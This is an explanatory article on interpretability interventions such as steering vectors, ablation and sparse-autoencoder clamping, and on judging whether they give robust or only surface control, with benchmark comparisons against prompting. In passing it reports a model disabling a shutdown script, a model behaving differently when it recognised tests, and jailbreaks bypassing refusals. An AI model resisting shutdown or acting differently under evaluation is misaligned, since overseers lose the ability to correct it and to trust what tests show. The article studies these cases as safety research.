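# Robust control or surface control: judging what interpretability-based interventions do to a model's behaviour

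## How interpretability is used to change what a model does

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers look for internal structures that track something a person would recognise, such as a topic, a tone or a mistake in a piece of code. They can then change such a structure and see whether the network's behaviour changes too. A deliberate change to a model's internal activity or weights is called an intervention. Researchers have tried interventions to make language models less toxic, less inclined to flatter the user or readier to refuse a request. They usually test an intervention first on inputs much like those used to design it. These tests don't show whether the change holds on other inputs, which matters more to anyone who wants to rely on it.

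### From text to activations

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It writes a paragraph by repeating this step, adding one token each time.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019 used in some early experiments), and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at the word "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights are the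 numbers that determine how each layer computes, and they stay fixed after training.

Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write this (leaving out a normalisation step) as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attentionₖ + MLPₖ

where hₖ is the vector after layer k. Unrolling the formula gives the original token vector plus the sum of everything that every component has added so far. This running total is the residual stream. Later layers read from it and have no record of which component contributed what. If an experimenter adds a vector of their own at layer 13, layer 14 processes it just as it would if layer 12 had written it there. Most interventions depend on this.

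Researchers choose which vector to add by relying on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, projecting an activation onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, so that any activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, while the weak form covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form, partly from the success of steering itself, but also enough counterexamples (concepts spread over several interacting dimensions, algorithms that need non-linear steps) to treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. They also warn that a direction that moves a model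 towards or away from refusing requests may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent many more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. A space of 1,600 dimensions can contain only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. If models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent concepts, single neurons will respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers look for directions instead. The directions will also overlap slightly, so pushing a vector along one also pushes it a little along many others, and these unintended changes grow with the size of the push.

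### The main interventions

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two sets of inputs, one that has the property of interest and one that lacks it. Record the activations at some layer for both, call them h₊ and h₋, and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

A steering vector made by subtracting one set of activations from another keeps every difference between the two sets, including differences nobody meant to introduce, so the design of the pairs matters a good deal. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that exhibits the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer, and recorded the activations at that letter. Even then the activations differed in two ways, by behaviour and by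 whether the letter was A or B. They separated by letter at every layer, but by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the model. For refusal, this separation appeared quite suddenly at layer 10 of the 7-billion-parameter model, so a refusal vector from layer 9 would presumably have captured very little about refusal.

Addition puts the vector back in while the model is running:

h′ = h + a·v

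The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. The experimenter also has to choose a layer and a set of token positions. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every position after the user's prompt, tried all the layers, and chose those with the largest effect. Addition shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, however strongly the concept was already present.

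Ablation removes the direction. Scale v to length one, u = v/|v|, and subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how far the activation h extends along the direction u. Ablation subtracts that component, so the dot product becomes exactly zero and the amount removed depends on the input. There is no strength to tune. A later layer may write the direction back in, so ablating it at a single layer does not guarantee that it stays absent from the layers after it.

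Clamping starts from a different way of finding directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock. An encoder computes how active each direction is, and a decoder adds the active ones up again:

fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h)·dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the i-th learned direction and fᵢ is its activity. Together they make up a latent of the autoencoder, which Anthropic's papers call a "feature". Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity. The penalty keeps most latents at zero most of the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such autoencoders on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three,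 an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Nobody picks the concepts in advance, as one does with a steering vector. Researchers, or another model working for them, look at the texts on which a latent is most active and give it a label afterwards. To clamp the latent is to hold its activity at a chosen value c, whatever the input. If the rest of the activation stays as it was, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, this comes to

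h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))·dᵢ

Experimenters usually state c as a multiple of the highest activity observed for that latent. Templeton and colleagues used values from minus five to ten times that maximum. The encoder never produces negative values, so a negative clamp puts the model in a state that no text would produce through that latent. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) acknowledged that pushing along a direction may produce internal states that are "extreme or 'ungrammatical'" for the model.

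All of these operations act on activations and stop when the experimenter switches them off. Weight editing makes the change permanent. If a weight matrix W writes to the residual stream, then replacing it with

W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

stops that matrix from ever writing along u. Doing so for every matrix that writes to the stream, the token embeddings included, has the effect of ablating u everywhere. More generally an editor computes a small correction ΔW and uses W + ΔW; algorithms that rewrite single facts in a model work in this way.

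The two usual ways of changing a model's behaviour are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt changes the input text and leaves the computation alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the user supplies only examples of good output or ratings of output, and the training algorithm determines which weights change and by how much. In an intervention, the researcher chooses the internal change and then observes its effect on the output. The distinction between fine-tuning and intervention is not perfectly sharp, since Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe weight editing as targeted fine-tuning in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Steering vectors take little compute. Panickssery and colleagues computed one in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas fine-tuning the same model on a thousand examples took ten minutes on two.

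### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and suppose someone wants to make its replies more polite. Two polite texts give the activations (3, 4) and (5, 6), and two rude ones give (0, 0) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so

v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

The length of v is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). The rude texts have projections of 0 and 2.8 onto u, and the polite ones have projections of 5 and 7.8, so the direction separates the examples.

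Suppose a new input has h = (2, 1). Its politeness reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, well inside the rude range. Suppose also that the model represents formality along the first axis, w = (1, 0), which overlaps with the politeness direction, as the two concepts do in life. For the clamp, let the latent's direction be u and its activity be the reading along u.

| Operation | New activation | Politeness (along u) | Formality (along w) |
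|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Add v, a = 1 | (5, 5) | 7 | 5 |
| Subtract v, a = −1 | (−1, −3) | −3 | −1 |
| Ablate u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clamp to 10 | (6.8, 7.4) | 10 | 6.8 |

Each operation has the intended effect on politeness but also changes formality as a side effect, and the strongest push changes it most. In a real model, two given directions usually overlap far less than they do here, but there are many more directions to overlap with.

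Another difficulty is that the same vector at the same strength can work on one input and fail on another. Suppose a second input has h = (−3, 1), with a politeness reading of −1. Adding v raises the reading to 4, whereas the first input reached 7. If the later layers produce a polite reply only when the reading exceeds 4.5, the intervention succeeds on the first input and fails on the second. Raising a to 2 makes it work on the second input but sends the first to 12, far beyond anything in the examples that defined the direction. A clamp would bring both inputs to the same reading, but it would also remove a difference between them that the model may have been using.

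### The hope of precise control

Before large language models, researchers solved word analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors, and put smiles on generated faces by shifting an image model's activations along a "smile" direction. In 2023 Turner and colleagues applied the same idea to text generation, using almost no data, and called it activation addition. They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the difference to its activations in later runs. With this vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of its usual insult. A wedding vector, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

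One argument for changing a model's activations directly is that a prompt can only draw out text the model already considers likely. For example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians has seen no eloquent mathematics, so there may be no prompt that elicits any, even though the model has learned both eloquence and mathematics. Changing the activations might bring out both at once.

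Other groups published related methods the same year. Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broader set of techniques for finding and manipulating concepts such as honesty. Panickssery and colleagues then replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds, to average out the noise, and tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model. They called the method contrastive activation addition and wrote that it allowed "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior". In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on where the method falls short, Braun (2025) explains that so many people found the approach attractive because intervening on the model's own representations might be more robust, and carry over better to new contexts, than treating the model as a black box.

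The early results were encouraging but mixed. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on fifty new questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. Larger multipliers damaged the quality of the text, so the team restricted their range.

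The idea reached a wide public through a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of the model with this latent turned up on its website for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would respond to a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge in the fog. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet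 pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", according to his blog note, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*.

This is strong evidence about the latent. The researchers had chosen its label from texts in which it was active, then turned it up in conversations where it would otherwise have been inactive, and the behaviour matched the label. Other latents passed similar tests. One responded to bugs in code. Clamping it high made the model invent an error message for a correct program, and clamping it low made the model predict the output a buggy program would have given without the bug. Such results are hard to explain if the directions play no part in producing the behaviour.

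Anthropic called the alteration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and it did target only one direction out of millions, at one layer. But its effect on behaviour was far from precise, since the bridge turned up in answers that had nothing to do with it. Templeton and colleagues had not set out to build a method of control. They steered the model to check that their latents had the effects the labels implied, and they say they had not rigorously compared the technique with other ways of steering.

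Anthropic returned to the question that autumn with 29 latents related to social bias and political opinion. When it adjusted the latents by moderate amounts, the model's scores on general-knowledge questions held up reasonably well. Larger adjustments lowered the scores and, in the worst cases, made the model unusable. The moderate adjustments did affect the model's behaviour, though not always in the way the latents' labels suggested. Turning up a latent for "gender bias awareness" increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%, although the latent was not especially active in texts about age. The texts that activate a latent show what it responds to, but researchers have to measure separately what the model does when the latent is forced on.

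Demonstrations of this kind show that a direction influences a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue that influence does not guarantee control, even when researchers have correctly identified the mechanism and confirmed its causal role. Anthropic's announcement says that the model brought up the bridge in response to "most queries", but it does not give a rate, identify the exceptions, or report how the fixation affected the model's arithmetic or code. These gaps did not matter for a joke that lasted a day, but someone who proposes to suppress deception by the same means would need to know on which inputs the suppression fails, how often, and what else the model loses. The conversation about a pelican does not provide this information. Braun reports that steering vectors that work on average often have no effect on particular inputs, and on some push the model the wrong way.

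## What separates surface control from robust control

Surface control changes behaviour on a narrow range of inputs, and outside that range the change fails, reverses or affects other behaviour. Robust control holds across a wide range of inputs and under pressure, and its side effects stay within a stated limit. Most interventions fall somewhere between the two. Clamping the Golden Gate latent, for example, worked across a wide range of inputs but had large side effects.

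A complete claim of control specifies the behaviour, the range of inputs, the acceptable side effects and the pressure the effect has to withstand. "This vector reduces sycophancy" specifies only the behaviour. A complete version, with invented numbers, might say that on medical questions in English, subtracting the vector lowers the share of replies that abandon a correct assessment from 30% to under 5%, reduces scores on a general-knowledge test by at most one point, and still works when the user objects up to three times. Readers can test that claim and see that it doesn't cover questions in Spanish or users who are trying to defeat the vector. Barez and colleagues ask for the same care with negative findings. A team that has searched only the highest-scoring tenth of a model's components should report that it found no mechanism for deception in those components, rather than that none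 exists.

### Seven claims of rising strength

| Claim | How it can fail although the previous one holds |
|---|---|
| 1. The intervention works on average, on inputs like those used to build it | (starting point) |
| 2. It works on nearly every such input | Large effects on some inputs hide absent or reversed effects on others |
| 3. It works on new kinds of input | A new language or format lacks the pattern the intervention relied on |
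| 4. It leaves related behaviour intact | A model that refuses everything also refuses harmful requests in every language |
| 5. It works on inputs chosen to defeat it | An attacker finds a rare input that ordinary users never type |
| 6. It works by changing the internal variable it names | A "toxicity" vector may only make the prose more formal |
| 7. It survives recovery and further training | Training on an unrelated task brings the old behaviour back |

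The order roughly reflects how much evidence each claim needs, but the later claims don't imply all the earlier ones. For example, an intervention that does nothing satisfies claim 4, and one that works through the right variable may still work on only a few inputs. A tester therefore has to check each claim that the intended use depends on.

The gap between claims 1 and 2 is the easiest to put in numbers. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention on a single input x as

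s(x) = M(original output) − M(output after the intervention)

where M is a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of a sycophantic answer. Suppose that on ten prompts the intervention lowers this probability by 0.4 six times, leaves it alone twice and raises it by 0.2 twice. The average effect is (6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2)/10 = 0.2, a respectable reduction, although the intervention failed on four prompts out of ten and did harm on two of them.

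Their survey also proposes a measure called behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which the size of s(x) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, coverage in this example is 80%, because the formula ignores the sign and so includes the two reversals. That is reasonable for the measure's original purpose of finding out whether a component plays a part in a behaviour. Someone judging control should count only effects in the intended direction, which gives 60%.

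Better training examples don't necessarily make steering reliable. Braun built steering vectors from seven types of training prompt and obtained seven different directions. All had a positive average effect, but the effect of each varied widely from input to input. Behaviours that responded well to one type of vector tended to respond well to the others. Braun therefore attributes the unreliability mainly to how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may approximate badly.

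Claim 3 concerns inputs of a kind that the designer did not use. Rewording is the mildest such change, and Barez and colleagues score it by comparing the effects on several paraphrases of the same prompt:

consistency = 1 − (variance of s)/(mean of s²)

If the effects on three paraphrases are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, the score is only 0.33. A tiny effect that never varies scores a perfect 1, so the score is useful only alongside the effect's size and direction. For larger shifts, they give the hypothetical example of a vector that reduces toxicity on a curated benchmark but fails on new slang or in other languages.

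To test claim 4, the tester checks more than one kind of neighbouring behaviour instead of the target behaviour. Claim 6 requires mediation tests, which check that the effect passes through the internal variable in question. Claim 7 matters most where other people can modify the model. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out a steering vector, and according to Barez and colleagues, even safety training often suppresses abilities without removing them, so later training on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behaviour back.

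### Average case and worst case

Claims 1 to 4 are mostly about averages and frequencies, while claim 5 is about the worst case. Let L(x) be 1 if the intervention fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds. A test on random prompts estimates the mean of L(x) over some distribution of inputs. A defender facing an attacker needs to know the maximum of L(x) over everything the attacker could submit, which is 1 if the intervention fails on even one of those inputs.

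Suppose a tester draws 500 prompts at random and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this clean result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. For a heavily used system this is a loose bound, since a million conversations at that rate would include 6,000 failures. Bringing the bound down to one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes independent draws, and 500 variations on twenty templates are closer to twenty draws than to 500.

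The bound holds only for the distribution the test prompts were drawn from. If 1% of those prompts are in Portuguese, and the intervention fails on one Portuguese prompt in ten but never in any other language, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and the tester has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 500 trials. If a company then offers the model in Brazil, the failure rate rises to about one prompt in ten because the mix of inputs has changed, even though nobody has attacked the model.

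An attacker makes the difference far larger. Suppose the intervention fails only on prompts with a certain odd ending, which one random prompt in a million has. Then 500 random trials have a 0.05% chance of including one. An attacker who finds that ending by searching can attach it to every request, raising the failure rate to 100%. Random trials can't bound the failure rate under attack, however many are run. A hundred failed attacks show that particular people found nothing with the methods and time they used, so a claim of adversarial robustness should be reported with the methods and effort behind it.

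### Prediction and control

Researchers disagree about how much a successful intervention proves. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability and use it to measure whether an explanation is correct. If a feature stands for references to Paris, turning it up should produce more of them. This test is useful because plausible labels are easy to produce. One sparse autoencoder latent they tested was labelled as references to coffee, but it sometimes encoded beans, and turning it up increased mentions of coffee only some of the time.

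The researchers compared four ways of reading activations on ten simple topics, such as yoga, chess and San Francisco. The methods were sparse autoencoders, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation to score the words the model might produce, and the tuned lens adds a learned correction. For each method, they edited the feature for a topic, converted the result back into an activation, and counted a success if the topic word appeared in the reply. The 210 prompts were open-ended enough to fit any of the topics. The researchers present this as the easiest setting, a kind of upper bound, so a high score supports claim 1 and little else. A separate rating of each reply's coherence gave partial evidence about side effects.

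The probes classified the topics with 100% accuracy on both training and test sentences, but as steering directions they needed much larger edits than the two lenses to reach reasonable success. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, had named this pattern the predict/control discrepancy, meaning that the best vector for predicting a behaviour may differ from the best vector for steering it.

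One explanation is that a probe picks up something that accompanies the concept and that later layers never use. Wattenberg and Viégas add a second. A model has to keep track of which word a concept belongs to, and adding the word vectors together would lose this. (A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would come out the same.) Suppose a layer solves the problem by transforming the previous token's vector with a fixed matrix A before adding it to the current one:

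t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content, the new activation can contain the current token's toxicity along v and the previous token's along Av. A probe trained at a harmless last word, such as "the", will learn Av and predict well, because the toxicity there lies along Av. Suppose the later layers compute the next word's toxicity as three times the reading along v plus the reading along Av. If both readings are 1 and the two directions are perpendicular, the total is 4. Removing the probe's direction lowers it only to 3, whereas removing v lowers it to 1. A sparse autoencoder would list v and Av as separate latents, so switching off one would leave the other in place.

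The toxicity example is hypothetical and comes from an analysis presented as speculative. There is firmer evidence for the discrepancy itself. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found no meaningful relation between the distance separating the activations for positive and negative examples and how well the resulting vector steered the model. A clean separation in activation space is therefore a poor reason to expect control.

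Intervention success is a misleading measure of correctness in some of Bhalla and colleagues' experiments. The edits made with sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those made with the lenses, even where both succeeded. If success proved an explanation correct, two almost unrelated directions would both be the model's representation of yoga. The test also favours the lenses, because their features are the model's output words and an edit succeeds when such a word appears. The measure can also be too strict, since a probe that reads a property accurately on new inputs is a good monitor even if adding its direction to the activations achieves nothing.

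### Control handles and internal variables

A steering vector can control a behaviour without being the variable that the model uses to produce it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, using a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, where the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request. The next is intervention, where changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The top rung is counterfactual and concerns a single case, such as whether a given change would have produced a refusal on a prompt that got past the model's safeguards.

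Evidence for a weaker claim about an intervention does not support a stronger one. If adding a vector makes a model refuse, the experimenter can conclude that intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions. The experiment does not establish that the vector is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). To argue that the vector corresponds to a real internal variable, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that it transfers to other distributions, affects a restricted part of the activation space and combines predictably with the model's other computations. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments.

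*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models and five traits, and found many geometrically different vectors with the same effect on behaviour. This could happen if the later layers ignore some direction n that is perpendicular to a steering vector v. Adding v and adding v + n would then have identical effects, even though the two vectors are almost perpendicular when n is long enough. Successful steering with one of them therefore can't show which direction carries the concept. This could become a practical problem if a new kind of input made the later layers sensitive to n, because the two vectors would then have different effects. In the experiments, though, the vectors remained equivalent across varied prompts and reliably moved behaviour in the intended direction.

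Requiring an identified variable before using any intervention is too strict. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, Google DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. They stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, and in their tests the model then always complied. They had controlled the behaviour in that setting, although nobody had identified an internal variable. Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this by matching the requirement to the task. Steering may need only the right group of related dimensions, while editing a single fact requires isolating the individual element.

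Identifying the variable that governs a behaviour does not guarantee robust control either. A team could find the variable that governs refusal on ordinary requests and still miss a jailbreak that bypasses it and produces a harmful answer.

### The pragmatic position

The shutdown investigation comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), in which DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety, finds a measurable proxy task for it, and uses the simplest method that works. On this view, a handle on the model's behaviour is enough if it helps with the task. The team's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Subtracting a vector for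 this recognition raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The auditors learned something they needed to know from the vector, although subtracting it only partly removed the problem and nobody had shown that it was the model's only representation of being tested.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for this approach. For much of 2024 they tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and learned little about whether the tool was useful. They had also expected probes built on a few interpretable latents to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs. Testing this on a proxy task showed that the prediction was mostly false, which they could not have learned from reconstruction scores.

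The pragmatic criterion fails when a method can succeed on the proxy without achieving the goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. They recommend that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxies and test them on other distributions. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy but fail on the real goal. They want researchers to state the assumption under which a result from one setting should hold in another, so that others can check it before deployment.

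How much this disagreement matters depends on whether the tester can sample the situations of interest. For the tone of customer-service replies, the operator can draw on real conversations, and a tested handle will probably be good enough. For a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or for models that do not exist yet, good performance on the available tests is weak evidence, and the argument for understanding the mechanism is much stronger. But that understanding is hard to get, and Joshi and colleagues concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that stops working does not raise an error, so an operator who relies on a handle has to keep measuring its effect after deployment.

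## Comparing an intervention with prompts and fine-tuning

A written instruction takes a minute to try, and a small fine-tune takes little longer, so a tester should compare an intervention with these first. If either changes the model's behaviour as much as the intervention does, with no more damage, the intervention needs some other justification. This comparison is relevant only to claim 1, that the intervention works on average on familiar inputs, but many interventions already do badly at this stage.

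The comparison is fair if all the methods target the same behaviour on the same inputs, and if the vector and the fine-tune use the same examples. The replies should also be equally coherent. A vector that makes replies more polite but leaves half of them unreadable isn't better than prompting the model to be polite.

### Choosing the strength

Experimenters can vary a steering vector's strength, so it produces a curve of results, where a prompt produces only one. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the strength from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. For most behaviours, the target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steeply throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths. If a study reports only one strength, its choice of strength can make the same vector look excellent or useless.

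The choice of steering strength can change whether steering appears to work better than prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A judge model scored the replies out of 100 for the trait and for coherence. At a strength that brought coherence to 80, a difference-in-means vector scored 74.8 for the traits, slightly above the 71.6 that prompting achieved. At a strength that made the steered replies as coherent as the prompted ones, the vector scored only 34.8. They calculated the vector's scores by interpolating between strengths that gave coherence just above and just below the target.

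The experimenter should also choose the strength on one set of inputs and measure the result on another. Suppose a vector's true score is 0.2 at each of 14 strengths, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of 14 independent measurements will then average about 0.37 by chance, whereas a single measurement of a prompt has no such upward bias. Tuning the strength separately for every task also overstates how well the vector would work for an operator who must keep one setting. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore tests each steering method at one fixed setting across scenarios.

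### AxBench

Most recent comparisons build on *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder latents for these models and collected 144 training examples for each concept. Half of the examples were replies that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary replies without it.

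In the detection task, a method scores texts for the presence of the concept. Some test texts are deliberately hard because they use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model has to carry out an everyday instruction and work the concept into its reply. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, chose the best strength on five of them and reported the score on the other five. A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

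score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A reply that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing, and neither does a perfect answer that never mentions the bridge.

Under this formula, a reply with three ratings of 1 scores 1, and no reply can score between 0 and 1. An average of m therefore means that a fraction between m/2 and m of the replies scored above 0. The last column of the table gives this range, and the other two give averages over the models and layers tested.

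| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Replies with any credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | – | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 | 34–68% |
| LoRA (small trained change to weights) | – | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 12–24% |
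| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| Latent chosen for best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 8–16% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 5–10% |

Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means vectors and linear probes detected concepts best but steered poorly, so the predict/control discrepancy appeared again, this time across 500 concepts. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made their steering slightly worse.

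A language model wrote a good prompt for each concept. When *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the procedure, the prompts averaged 93 tokens and scored 1.079 on the 9-billion-parameter model, almost exactly the original result. Prompting also gained most from the larger model. With interventions at layer 20, ReFT-r1's score rose from 0.51 on the small model to 0.63 on the large one, while prompting's score rose from 0.73 to 1.08.

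The comparison may be unfair to latents for two reasons. Wu and colleagues concede that the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas, so a latent may have steered well towards something other than its label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable when studying what a latent represents, but someone who only wants the behaviour has no reason to discount the advantage.

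### Attempts to close the gap

Several groups replied that the problem was the choice of latents, not the sparse autoencoders themselves. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose latents by their effect on the model's output and reported nearly three times AxBench's score for autoencoders on the 9-billion-parameter model. The original scores for that model were 0.19 and 0.14, depending on the layer, so tripling them gives about half of what prompting achieved.

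Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled latents using the tags on posts in Stack Exchange forums and chose a strength for each latent by cross-validation. On several of the forums, their latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tune, but that fine-tune had scored only about 0.6 on this model, and prompting still did better. The new labels were simpler, which raised the prompting score too, so part of the improvement came from easier concepts.

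Trained interventions have come closer. Heyman and Vandeputte began by measuring what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others, whereas ordinary activation addition pushes equally hard everywhere. They then trained an intervention to reproduce the uneven pattern:

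h′ = h + a·max(0, w·h + b)·z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly to steer at each token, based on that token's activation. Applied at every layer, this method scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. HyperSteer, which trains a separate network to produce a vector from a description of the concept, also scored slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 and 1.091.

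These gains are real but more limited than the first-place ranking suggests. The lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 to 0.045 on the larger model, and the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% with the best intervention and 85.7% with prompting. The method also learns from the changes or replies that prompts produce, so it is in a sense a compressed prompt. Its success shows that a simple edit can reproduce much of a prompt's effect, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability researchers have found a better way to control the behaviour than prompting.

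Rankings on AxBench also depend on how fluent and relevant an output must be to count. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored several methods by their percentage improvement over the unsteered model, counting only results whose fluency and relevance ratings met a minimum. Raising this minimum from 1.0 to 1.5 out of 2 narrowed the gap between methods from 186 points to 46, because scores fell most for the methods with the strongest effects.

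The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They ran 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and, for each method with adjustable strength, traced the whole curve of effect against damage. Damage included losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage overall. This held for Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which on the larger model raised the concept rating by 1.30 on the two-point scale but caused an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

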